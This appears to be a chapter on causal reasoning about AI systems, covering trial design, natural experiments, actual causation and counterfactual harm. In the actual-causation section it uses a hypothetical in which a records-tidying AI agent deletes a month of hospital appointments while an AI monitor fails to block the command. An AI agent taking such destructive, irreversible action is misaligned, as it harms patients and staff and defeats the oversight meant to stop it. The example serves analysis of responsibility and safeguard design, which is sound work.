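METR had no control group when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

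This assessment compares Anthropic's progress with its own earlier progress, so it has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison. METR could rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but much of the other evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Unlike the 19% from the first trial, the 80% is an expert judgement about a world without the system.

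### A control group surrounded by users

The argument for random assignment assumed that each person's result depends only on whether that person has the tool. Often it also depends on who else has it, which statisticians call interference. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a person's outcome, where *a* is 1 if that person has the system and *b* is 1 if everyone else does. A small trial of a widely used system estimates the average of

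*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)

because nearly everyone outside the trial still has it. The effect of removing the system from the world involves a different comparison:

*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

The two differ by *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use the system. Felton's friends who stay on social media after one person quits are an example. A trial that withholds the system from a few individuals cannot measure this effect, however many tasks it covers.

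In software, an AI tool can also affect the colleagues of the person using it. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Both coding assistants and coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

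A hypothetical team of ten developers shows how this could mislead a trial. Each developer finishes 10 changes a week. Five of them then get an agent and write enough code to finish 14 each, but everyone on the team has more code to review and so finishes two fewer changes a week. The five with the agent now finish 12 each and the others finish 8. A trial would show a gain of four changes a week per developer, even though the team still finishes 100 in total.

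Interference can also make a system look less useful than it is, for example if the control group learns from solutions that the treatment group found with AI. People in the control group may also use AI secretly. If a tool saves each user 10 hours, and all of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it, the groups differ by only 7 hours on average.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these and other problems. It recommends tracking who uses AI and reporting the effect of *offering* the tool separately from the effect on those who use it. Where people influence their teammates, researchers can assign whole teams instead of individuals. This would expose the problem in the invented team, because a team with agents would finish no more changes than a team without them. Assigning whole teams would not remove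 the influence of rival firms, customers or anyone else outside the teams.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also justify what the control group gets, which could be no tool, a different tool, the usual way of working or a dummy interface with the AI features turned off. Using the dummy keeps the benefits of a better screen layout from being attributed to the AI. However, it does not measure the effect of removing the whole product, since a buyer who gives up the AI may also lose the layout.

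If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the trial averages over two systems, and its result may not hold for either. The guidelines recommend fixing the version for the length of the study, but many users may have moved to a newer one by the time the results appear. The guidelines have not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by the research community.

### When every customer loses a model

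In June 2026, a US export control directive took Claude Fable 5 away from every customer for 19 days, three days after developers had started using it. No ordinary trial could have withheld the model from all of its customers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event makes the change that an experimenter would otherwise make.

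Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. To allow for anything that affected both groups alike, Hua compared the change in this share among Fable 5 users with the change among the others. This works if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the suspension.

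Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. During the suspension, about three quarters of the former users' changes were labeled as written with help from Opus 4.8. The estimate therefore mainly compares Fable 5 with its closest substitute and doesn't show how these developers would have managed with no AI.

The outcome also left little room for improvement. Even before Fable 5 came out, 92.7% of this group's changes entered a project within a week. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves, so acceptance is weak evidence that anyone else found the work useful. Fable 5 could have improved the code a good deal without affecting this measure. METR's pilot found a large advantage for Fable 5, but it compared the model with an older version of Opus and measured how fast the resulting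 script ran.

### Bots that stop choosing

Experimenters can also leave the system running and remove the user. Critics had suggested that YouTube's recommendations pushed people towards extreme political videos, but what people watch also reflects what they like. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to try to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of users' preferences.

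The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

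Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored how partisan each video was and calculated

preference = *y*<sub>control</sub> − *y*<sub>algorithm</sub>

where *y*<sub>control</sub> is the score of the bot that copied the user and *y*<sub>algorithm</sub> is the score of a bot that followed recommendations. A positive result means that the user watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have chosen. After they allowed for the kinds of video each user had watched before, the gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos, and it did not grow as the bots went on watching.

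In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a longer far-right history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflects users' own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

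The experiment gives good evidence that blindly following YouTube's recommendations led these users' accounts to less partisan videos than the users had chosen. It doesn't show what the users would have watched without a recommender, because the copied histories come from people who used YouTube with its recommendations switched on. The three bots remove the user's choice, but the recommender is present on both sides of the comparison.

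In an invented example, a user would have watched videos with an average score of 0.05 if YouTube had never recommended anything. Years of recommendations gave the user a taste for stronger material, and the average is now 0.20. A bot that follows today's recommendations gets 0.10. Subtracting the bot's score from the user's gives a preference of 0.10, so the recommender appears to moderate what the user watches. But the user's score is 0.15 higher than it would be if the recommender had never existed.

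The recommender could also contribute to extreme viewing without changing anyone's tastes. If a user always picks the most extreme of the 30 videos in the sidebar, the recommender made that video easy to find, but a bot that takes the top suggestion will rarely choose it. The bots' results are compatible with either a harmless recommender or one that supplies extreme videos mainly to people who look for them.

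### Taking the tool away again

The viewers' tastes in that example would remain if YouTube switched off its recommendations. Using AI may similarly change doctors' skills in ways that last after the AI is withdrawn. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance, so doctors who were used to working with AI did some examinations without it.

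The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before AI was introduced. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

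Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% before the tool arrived to 22.4% afterward, with an interval for the fall from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the doctors had come to rely on the tool, that would explain the fall. A trial that began after the tool arrived would compare 25.3% detection with the tool to 22.4% without it. AI would then appear to add 2.9 points, although a gap of that size could easily be chance with so few patients. Detection with the tool was 3.1 points lower than detection before AI.

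The fall may have other causes, because this part of the study was observational. No group of centres went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, and busier doctors may find less. The lower rate remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

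Even so, the study shows why withdrawing a tool may not restore earlier conditions. To test fairly what would have happened without the tool, researchers would need to randomly choose some centres never to adopt it and follow them over the same period. The 2026 trial guidelines recommend measuring loss of skill in both groups, since some harms may appear only after long use or after the tool is withdrawn.

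### What a trial can say about one outcome

The guidelines suggest a standard form for stating a result, which includes the people and tasks studied, what access people had to the system, the estimated change with its interval, the alternative to the system, and the period of the study. A well-run trial can supply all of these, but the change it reports is still an average.

Very different effects on individual cases can produce the same average. A tool that saves an average of 2 hours per task might save 2 hours on every task. Or, if half the tasks are long and half are short, it might save 8 hours on each long task and add 4 hours to each short one.

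Recording more about each task before the random draw helps researchers tell these two cases apart. If developers estimate beforehand which tasks are long, for example, researchers can compare long tasks done with AI to long tasks done without it. TFD makes this kind of comparison when it splits tasks by expected time saved. Because each developer in METR's trial did some tasks with AI and some without, TFD could also estimate an effect for each developer. The largest estimated speed-up was 25%. Each estimate is still an average over one person's tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI saved the developer any time on a particular bug.

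A trial can nearly settle whether the system caused a particular outcome if that outcome almost never happens without the system. If practically nobody in a large control group could finish a task in a day, and a similar person with the system did, the system almost certainly made the difference. Most outcomes that people credit to AI or blame on it also happen without it. For those, the group rates usually give only a range for the probability that the system caused the individual outcome, and narrowing that range requires looking at how that outcome came about.

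## Whether the system caused one particular outcome

A hospital may know exactly how an outcome came about, including which alarm sounded and who answered it, and still struggle to say what caused it. The difficulty lies in what "cause" means for a single event, which more data would not settle. Philosophers call this kind of causation actual causation.

### Remove it and see

The obvious test is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, found this idea in David Hume, who defined a cause as something regularly followed by its effect or, "in other words", something without which the effect would never have existed. Lewis pointed out that these are two different definitions and built a theory on the second. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

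Lewis decides what would have happened by comparing possible worlds. "If the alarm had not sounded, the nurse would not have come" is true if some world with no alarm and no nurse resembles ours more closely than any world with no alarm and a nurse. The closest world with no alarm usually matches ours until just before the event, then departs from it by a small miracle. The patient is as ill as before but the alarm fails to sound, so we don't reason backwards from a silent alarm to a healthy patient.

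In a structural causal model, an intervention does the work of the miracle, because it overrides one equation and leaves the others alone. The but-for test then takes one line. If *X* = *x* and *Y* = *y* both happened, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of *Y* = *y* when some other value *x*′ gives

*Y*<sub>x′</sub> ≠ *y*

### Where the test goes wrong

Suppose that an AI tool and an ordinary bedside monitor both watch a patient on an invented ward. Either alarm is enough to bring a nurse. Let *A* and *B* be 1 if the AI alarm and the bedside alarm sound, and *R* be 1 if a nurse responds:

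*R* = max(*A*, *B*)

A patient deteriorates, an AI alarm and a bedside alarm both sound, and a nurse comes. If either alarm alone had been silent, the nurse would still have come, so by the but-for test neither alarm caused the nurse to come. Lewis left out such cases, known as overdetermination, because he lacked "firm naive opinions about them". Anyone studying AI will meet them often, since engineers deliberately install redundant safeguards.

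In the next room, an infusion pump is delivering too much of a drug. An AI controller stops it half a second before a nurse presses the stop button. Let *C* be 1 if the controller sends its command, *N* be 1 if the nurse presses the button, *H* be 1 if the nurse's press is what stops the pump, and *S* be 1 if the pump stops:

*H* = *N* × (1 − *C*)

*S* = max(*C*, *H*)

In this case of preemption, the AI's command stopped the pump and the nurse's press had no effect. The command still fails the but-for test, because without it the nurse's press would have stopped the pump.

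Lewis had an answer to some cases of preemption. He counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them and each depends on the one before. Suppose the nurse sees a message that the AI is about to stop the pump, and steps back. If the command had then got lost, nobody would have stopped the pump. The stop depends on the command in transit, which depends on the AI's decision, so the chain is complete. But if the nurse presses the button regardless, the pump would have stopped even if the command had got lost, so the stop doesn't depend on the command and the chain is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes this late form of preemption as one of the biggest difficulties for Lewis's theory.

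The pump stopping half a second later need not count as a different event. Lewis resisted distinguishing events this finely because it makes almost anything a cause. A large dinner can slow a poison and so delay a death, but few people would say that the dinner caused the death. If the half second matters because of the extra drug, it is better to treat the dose as the outcome.

The but-for test can also find too many causes. A software agent tidying the hospital's records sends a command that deletes a month of appointments, and an AI monitor that should have blocked the command lets it through. With *G* for the agent's command, *M* for a block by the monitor and *D* for the deletion,

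*D* = *G* × (1 − *M*)

The but-for test faces the problem of omissions. If the monitor had blocked the command, the appointments would have survived, so its failure to block it is a but-for cause of their loss. That seems right, but the appointments would also have survived if the hospital's cook had walked in and unplugged the server, so the cook's failure to do that is a but-for cause too.

### Halpern's definition

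The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. A set of variables **X** with values **x** is an actual cause of *Y* = *y* if it meets these conditions:

1. **X** = **x** and *Y* = *y* both actually happened.
2. There are other values **x**′, and a set **W** of other variables with actual values **w**, such that setting **X** to **x**′ while holding **W** at **w** changes the outcome: *Y*<sub>x′,w</sub> ≠ *y*.
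3. No smaller part of **X** meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the most important because it lets us hold other parts of the story as they were while we change the candidate. **W** may be empty, which reduces the condition to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. The third condition rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

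For the pump, we hold *H* at 0, because the nurse's press did not in fact stop it. If we also set *C* to 0, the pump keeps running, so the AI's command is a cause. The nurse's press is not a cause, because the pump stops without it whatever we hold fixed.

This verdict is about how the pump stopped. It doesn't mean the patient was better off for having the AI, because the nurse would have stopped the pump half a second later. The AI did stop the pump, but a vendor who lists the incident as a rescue may be wrong that it helped the patient.

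In the case with two alarms, if we silence the AI alarm and leave the bedside alarm as it was, the nurse still comes. Only silencing both keeps the nurse away, so the two alarms together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each alarm would be a cause by itself, because those versions also let us give other variables values that they did not have. If we imagine that the bedside alarm was silent, the AI alarm makes the difference. But this also leads to strange results. In one example (with names added here), a prisoner dies because Carl loads and fires a gun. Ann has loaded a gun for Bob, who never fires it. Under the 2001 version, Ann's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because we can imagine that Bob fired and Carl didn't.

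The 2005 version fixed that case but not all of them. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two losing votes are not causes of the win. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the losing votes become causes under both earlier versions, because we can now imagine some of the winner's supporters voting for the newcomer instead. The losing votes are not causes under the modified definition, which doesn't allow us to imagine such changes.

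None of the versions solves the problem of the cook. The monitor's silence and the cook's absence are both but-for causes, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions.

### Degrees of responsibility

A voter in an 11–0 landslide seems to matter less than a voter in a 6–5 squeaker, even if both helped to cause the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a degree of responsibility:

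1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. Something that isn't a cause scores 0. In a 6–5 vote, changing any one of the six winning votes would change the result, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

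The measure uses the 2001 definition, since the modified one doesn't allow such switches. Under the modified definition, any six of the eleven votes are jointly a cause, because the candidate loses if all six change.

| Outcome | Causes | Changes needed (*k*) | Degree of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote won 11–0 | 11 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Vote won 6–5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Vote won 100–99 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
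| Nurse called by two alarms | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

As the last column shows, the degrees are not shares of a total. A hospital can't use an alarm's score of 1/2 to justify paying its AI vendor half of a bonus, since in another case the scores might add up to six. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores the same as each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, although the hundred may reasonably feel that they share the responsibility. They thought that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

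Criticality is useful for designing safeguards. If three monitors each block a dangerous command, each scores 1/3 for the block, and Chockler and Halpern observe that a system with such scores can survive two failures. But if all three monitors let the command through, each scores 1 for the damage, because any one of them could have prevented it. Adding redundant monitors therefore lowers each one's score for a success but not for a failure. Chockler writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. However, it doesn't account for what anyone knew or intended, which also matters to blame.

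The score for the AI that stopped the pump depends on which imagined situations we allow. One possibility is that the AI sent no command and the nurse pressed the button, but the press still failed. If we allow this, nothing else has to change and the AI scores 1. If we rule it out because the button works, we have to imagine that the nurse never pressed the button. That is one change, so the AI scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern work through the same choice with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and their method permits either answer.

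### Whoever writes the model influences the verdict

The vendor of the AI alarm might dislike being only part of a cause. Suppose it adds one variable to the model, *L*, which is 1 if the bedside alarm sounds alone:

*L* = *B* × (1 − *A*)

*R* = max(*A*, *L*)

In this model, a nurse comes for the same combinations of alarms as in the old one. But both alarms sounded, so *L* was 0. We may hold it at 0, and silencing the AI alarm then keeps the nurse away. The AI alarm is now a cause by itself, and the bedside alarm isn't even part of a cause. The maker of the bedside alarm could use a similar model to get the opposite result.

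Halpern gives this construction for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started. He defends the result on the grounds that someone who adds only that variable has shown that they care whether lightning was responsible, and the verdict answers their question. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, likewise call it a feature that closely related models can give different verdicts. They think this rightly moves the argument to which model better represents what happened, and they say that lawyers argue this way all the time.

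That defence works well when two sides each offer a model and somebody neutral chooses between them. It works less well when only the vendor understands the system well enough to write a model. Philosophers have proposed rules for what makes a model suitable, or apt. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 2010 that adding variables should not overturn the verdict. The vendor's model fails this rule, because each alarm becomes a cause if we add variables for the AI alarm sounding alone and for both alarms sounding together. But nobody can try every addition, and the rules are still in dispute. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, quotes a complaint that philosophers have done relatively little to establish what someone commits to by endorsing such a model.

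The choice of values matters as much as the choice of variables. In causal models, causes are usually the values of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains, so the absence of an AI system has to be a value too. Lewis later wrote that to imagine an event absent is to imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". A modeller also has to put some value in its place, because every downstream equation needs an input.

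Suppose the hospital's AI tool found a tumour that the older software would also have found but an unaided radiologist would have missed. If the variable for the hospital's equipment can be "AI tool" or "nothing", the AI tool is a cause of the detection. If it can only be "AI tool" or "older software", the tool is not a cause. If all three values are available, the tool is a cause again, because the definition requires only one alternative that changes the outcome. A modeller could therefore make the tool a cause of almost any detection by adding a value for a tool that hides tumours.

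Writing the equation for "nothing" also requires deciding what "nothing" means. After coming to rely on the tool, the radiologist can no longer find six of the tumours unaided. The tool is a cause of their detection if "nothing" means that it broke down this morning, but not if it means that the hospital never bought it, because the radiologist would then still be able to find them.

Some philosophers build the alternative into the causal claim. On the contrastive account that Jonathan Schaffer and others defend, a full claim has the form "*c* rather than *c*\* caused *e* rather than *e*\*". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused her illness, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Similarly, having the AI tool rather than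 no software caused the hospital to find the tumour, but having it rather than the older software did not. Both statements can be true, and each states its baseline. The contrast does not help with the two alarms, though, because removing either one still changes nothing.

### Ruling out the cook with norms

A tool patches a server against an attack that the attacker has already called off, and the server survives. Let *T* be 1 if the attack comes, *P* be 1 if the tool installs the patch and *V* be 1 if the server survives:

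*V* = max(1 − *T*, *P*)

This equation has the same form as the one for the alarms. The missing attack and the patch are each enough for the server to survive, just as each alarm is enough to bring the nurse. But most people would credit the alarms and not the patch, because there was no attack to protect the server from. A definition based only on the equations has to treat the two cases alike. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such cases that causality must involve more than the equations. The modified definition reduces the problem, because it counts the patch as only part of a cause, together with the attacker's change of mind.

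*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen under standards such as morals, laws, company policies and the proper working of a machine. Under their rule, to show that something is a cause, we have to describe a world that is at least as normal as the actual one and in which changing that thing changes the outcome. Causes can also be better or worse, depending on how normal that world is.

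Under the rule, the monitor's failure to block the command is a cause of the deletion. Blocking such commands is the monitor's job, so a world in which it blocks this one is at least as normal as ours. The cook's absence is not a cause, because a world in which a cook bursts in and unplugs the server is less normal than ours.

The rule also helps with systems that create a danger and then remove it. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, and a second bodyguard then adds poison so that the two can appear to have foiled an attack. If the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. But the second bodyguard would not have added the poison without the antidote, so the ranking can exclude a world with poison and no antidote as abnormal. The AI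 driver that seemed to rescue its passengers at every bend gets false credit in much the same way.

Whether the patch counts as a cause depends on how often the network is attacked. Halpern and Hitchcock consider an antidote given against a poisoning that never happened, and assume that poison and antidote are both unusual. The actual world and the world needed for the test then each contain one unusual event, so neither ranks as more normal than the other, and the antidote is not a cause. By the same reasoning, the patch is not a cause if attacks are rare. On a network that attackers probe every day, an attack is normal, so the patch may count as a cause.

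Some evidence suggests that people judge causes this way. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none left to take an important message. The assistant was allowed to take pens, but the professor was not. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both. The difference largely disappeared in a later experiment where the professor was also allowed to take a pen.

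### Should causation depend on norms?

Many philosophers dislike this because whether a monitor's silence caused a loss of data looks like a question of fact, yet the answer now depends on what the monitor was supposed to do. People who disagree about duties would then also disagree about causes. Lewis wanted a "nondiscriminatory" concept of causation, on which every factor that makes a difference is a cause, and he treated our habit of picking out one factor as a separate matter. On that view the cook's absence is also a cause, and we don't mention it because it wouldn't interest anyone.

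Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that experimenters could in principle test them by intervening. They think actual causation is a more specialised idea. People use it after the fact to assign responsibility and decide what to fix, so it is reasonable for norms to affect it. They add that people can criticise a choice of norms. For example, a lawyer who called it normal for a safety monitor to ignore deletions would have to defend that claim in court.

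The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different objection from Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer, who doubt that any single, well-defined notion of normality could give clear verdicts. They think the problem cases come from poor models, and that we should leave out possibilities nobody takes seriously, such as the Queen watering a stranger's flowers. That rule would also exclude the cook. But somebody still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and that decision looks a lot like a judgement of normality made earlier in the process. Halpern and Hitchcock's version at least keeps the judgement separate from the equations, so a reader who rejects the judgement can change the ranking without rebuilding the model.

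This flexibility is a problem because the ranking can support nearly any position on omissions. If not acting is always more normal than acting, no omission is ever a cause, including the monitor's. If acting and not acting are equally normal, every omission is a cause, including the cook's. It can also be unclear whether something is an omission at all. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding their breath has done something or failed to do something. The same question applies to a monitor that reads a dangerous command and labels it safe.

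A further problem is that what an AI system usually does can be far from what it ought to do. Suppose the monitor misses half of all dangerous commands. Its silence is then common but still a failure to do its job. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and shift some of the responsibility to the homeowner for choosing someone unreliable. The hospital that bought the monitor is in the homeowner's position.

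Some norms can't help us decide whether a system caused an outcome. If the hospital's only rule is that its AI systems must not cause harm, we would have to know whether the monitor caused harm before we could tell whether it broke the rule. The hospital needs a rule that someone can check without knowing this, such as a list of commands the monitor must block.

### Checking the definition on a large system

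The examples so far have few enough variables to check by hand. With 30 other variables, an investigator could hold any of more than a billion sets fixed while changing the candidate. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single value is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. Anyone given the right set can quickly confirm that it works, but no known method always finds such a set in polynomial time. Deciding whether something is a cause under the earlier definitions is harder still. In practice, an investigator can often guess what to hold fixed from the story, as with the nurse's press that did nothing. Showing that something was *not* a cause is harder, because the investigator must rule out every set.

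These definitions also assume that each equation gives one definite result, which is a poor fit for an AI agent whose choices are partly random. For such cases, Lewis suggested asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the candidate cause. But a cause can make its effect less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of surgery that greatly reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack and then brings one on. Something can also make an outcome more likely without causing it. If the AI's stop command had some chance of failing, the nurse's press made the pump more likely to stop, even though the command reached the pump first and stopped it.

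The definitions apply as before if someone has saved the agent's random numbers and holds them fixed, but nobody can do the same for the nurse.

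## Whether the system left someone worse off

The AI controller caused the infusion pump to stop, but the patient was hardly better off, because the nurse would have stopped it half a second later. Similarly, a system can cause a bad outcome for someone who would have suffered just as much without the system. Whether the system harmed that person depends on what counts as harm.

The usual answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an act harms a person who would have been better off without it and benefits a person who would have been worse off without it. It applies the but-for test to well-being and has some of the same weaknesses.

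### Two objections

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) address the two problems that Bradley thought most serious in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

Preemption is one problem for the comparative account. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so under this account the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The account implies that the drone didn't harm the refugees, which is hard to accept.

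The other problem is that the account treats failing to benefit someone as harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him, though most people would say Batman merely didn't do him a favour.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, defend the comparative account of harm by explicitly stating the default action against which an action is compared. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that she keeps the golf clubs, so keeping them does him no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

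For preemption, they hold the backup fixed, as Halpern does. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, they compare this with a world in which neither robs him, and call the difference the direct harm. They don't want to hold the backup fixed when Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They think the relevant comparison there includes the torture, and by that measure Alice did no harm. The equations are the same for a thief who steals one dollar and prevents a theft of two, but they do count that as a harm. They conclude that direct and total harm are different and that people have to say which they mean. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom.

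Some philosophers have given up the but-for comparison. According to *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), a popular alternative is that an event harms people if it *causes* them to be worse off. The paper defends a version with a historical baseline.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. If an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm compared with a default action *ā* is

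*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>y\*</sub> P(*Y*<sub>ā</sub> = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *U* measures how good a result is for the person affected, and *y*\* stands for each outcome the default might have produced. The probability is conditional on what actually happened to this person. The formula adds up the shortfalls relative to the default and ignores cases where the default would have been worse, which count as benefits instead. Averaged over outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

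Their medical example shows what an average can hide. Half of the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
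| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments have a net benefit of 30 points, but only Treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 for this reason.

We get 10% by assuming that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't. The figure would be 20% if the allergy affected only patients who would have recovered, and zero if it affected only those who wouldn't. As with the radiologist's tumours, average results can't show which patients are affected, and we need to know how Treatment 1 works to know that it is harmless. When nobody knows the mechanism, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest harm consistent with the data. Here that is 20% for both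 treatments, so this cautious method would not distinguish between them, which was the reason for the definition.

To make an agent avoid harm, they have it maximise *U* − λ*h*, where a larger λ makes the agent more reluctant to do harm. Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels. It makes the clever trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below that.

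### Why outcome records are not enough

A designer might try to get the same behaviour without counterfactuals, for example by scoring deaths after Treatment 2 lower than deaths after Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no such scoring rule works everywhere. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and does less expected harm. For any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in how outcomes arise would make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The theorem assumes that there are a default action and at least two others, and that no action is so good or bad in itself that its outcome doesn't matter.

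The proof constructs two worlds with identical outcome statistics. Suppose two treatments have equal survival rates in both. In one world, the first treatment kills more patients who would have lived untreated, and in the other world the second does. The objective depends only on the statistics, so it ranks the treatments the same way in both worlds. Whichever treatment it ranks higher is therefore the more harmful one in one of the worlds.

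This shows that a dangerous change exists, but not that it is likely. It also creates a difficulty for the proposed remedy, because an agent with a harm penalty can't use outcome records to tell these worlds apart either, so it needs a correct causal model from somewhere else. Richens and colleagues prove that their objective avoids strictly harmful choices, but the proof assumes that the agent has such a model, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

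They also applied the penalty to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, and harm meant that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the best average result was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 reduced it to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement. These figures come from a model, not from patients given lower doses to reduce harm, and they count only symptoms, not side effects. They show that the dose with the best average result can be a poor choice for someone who cares about harm.

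### Harm compared with a default utility

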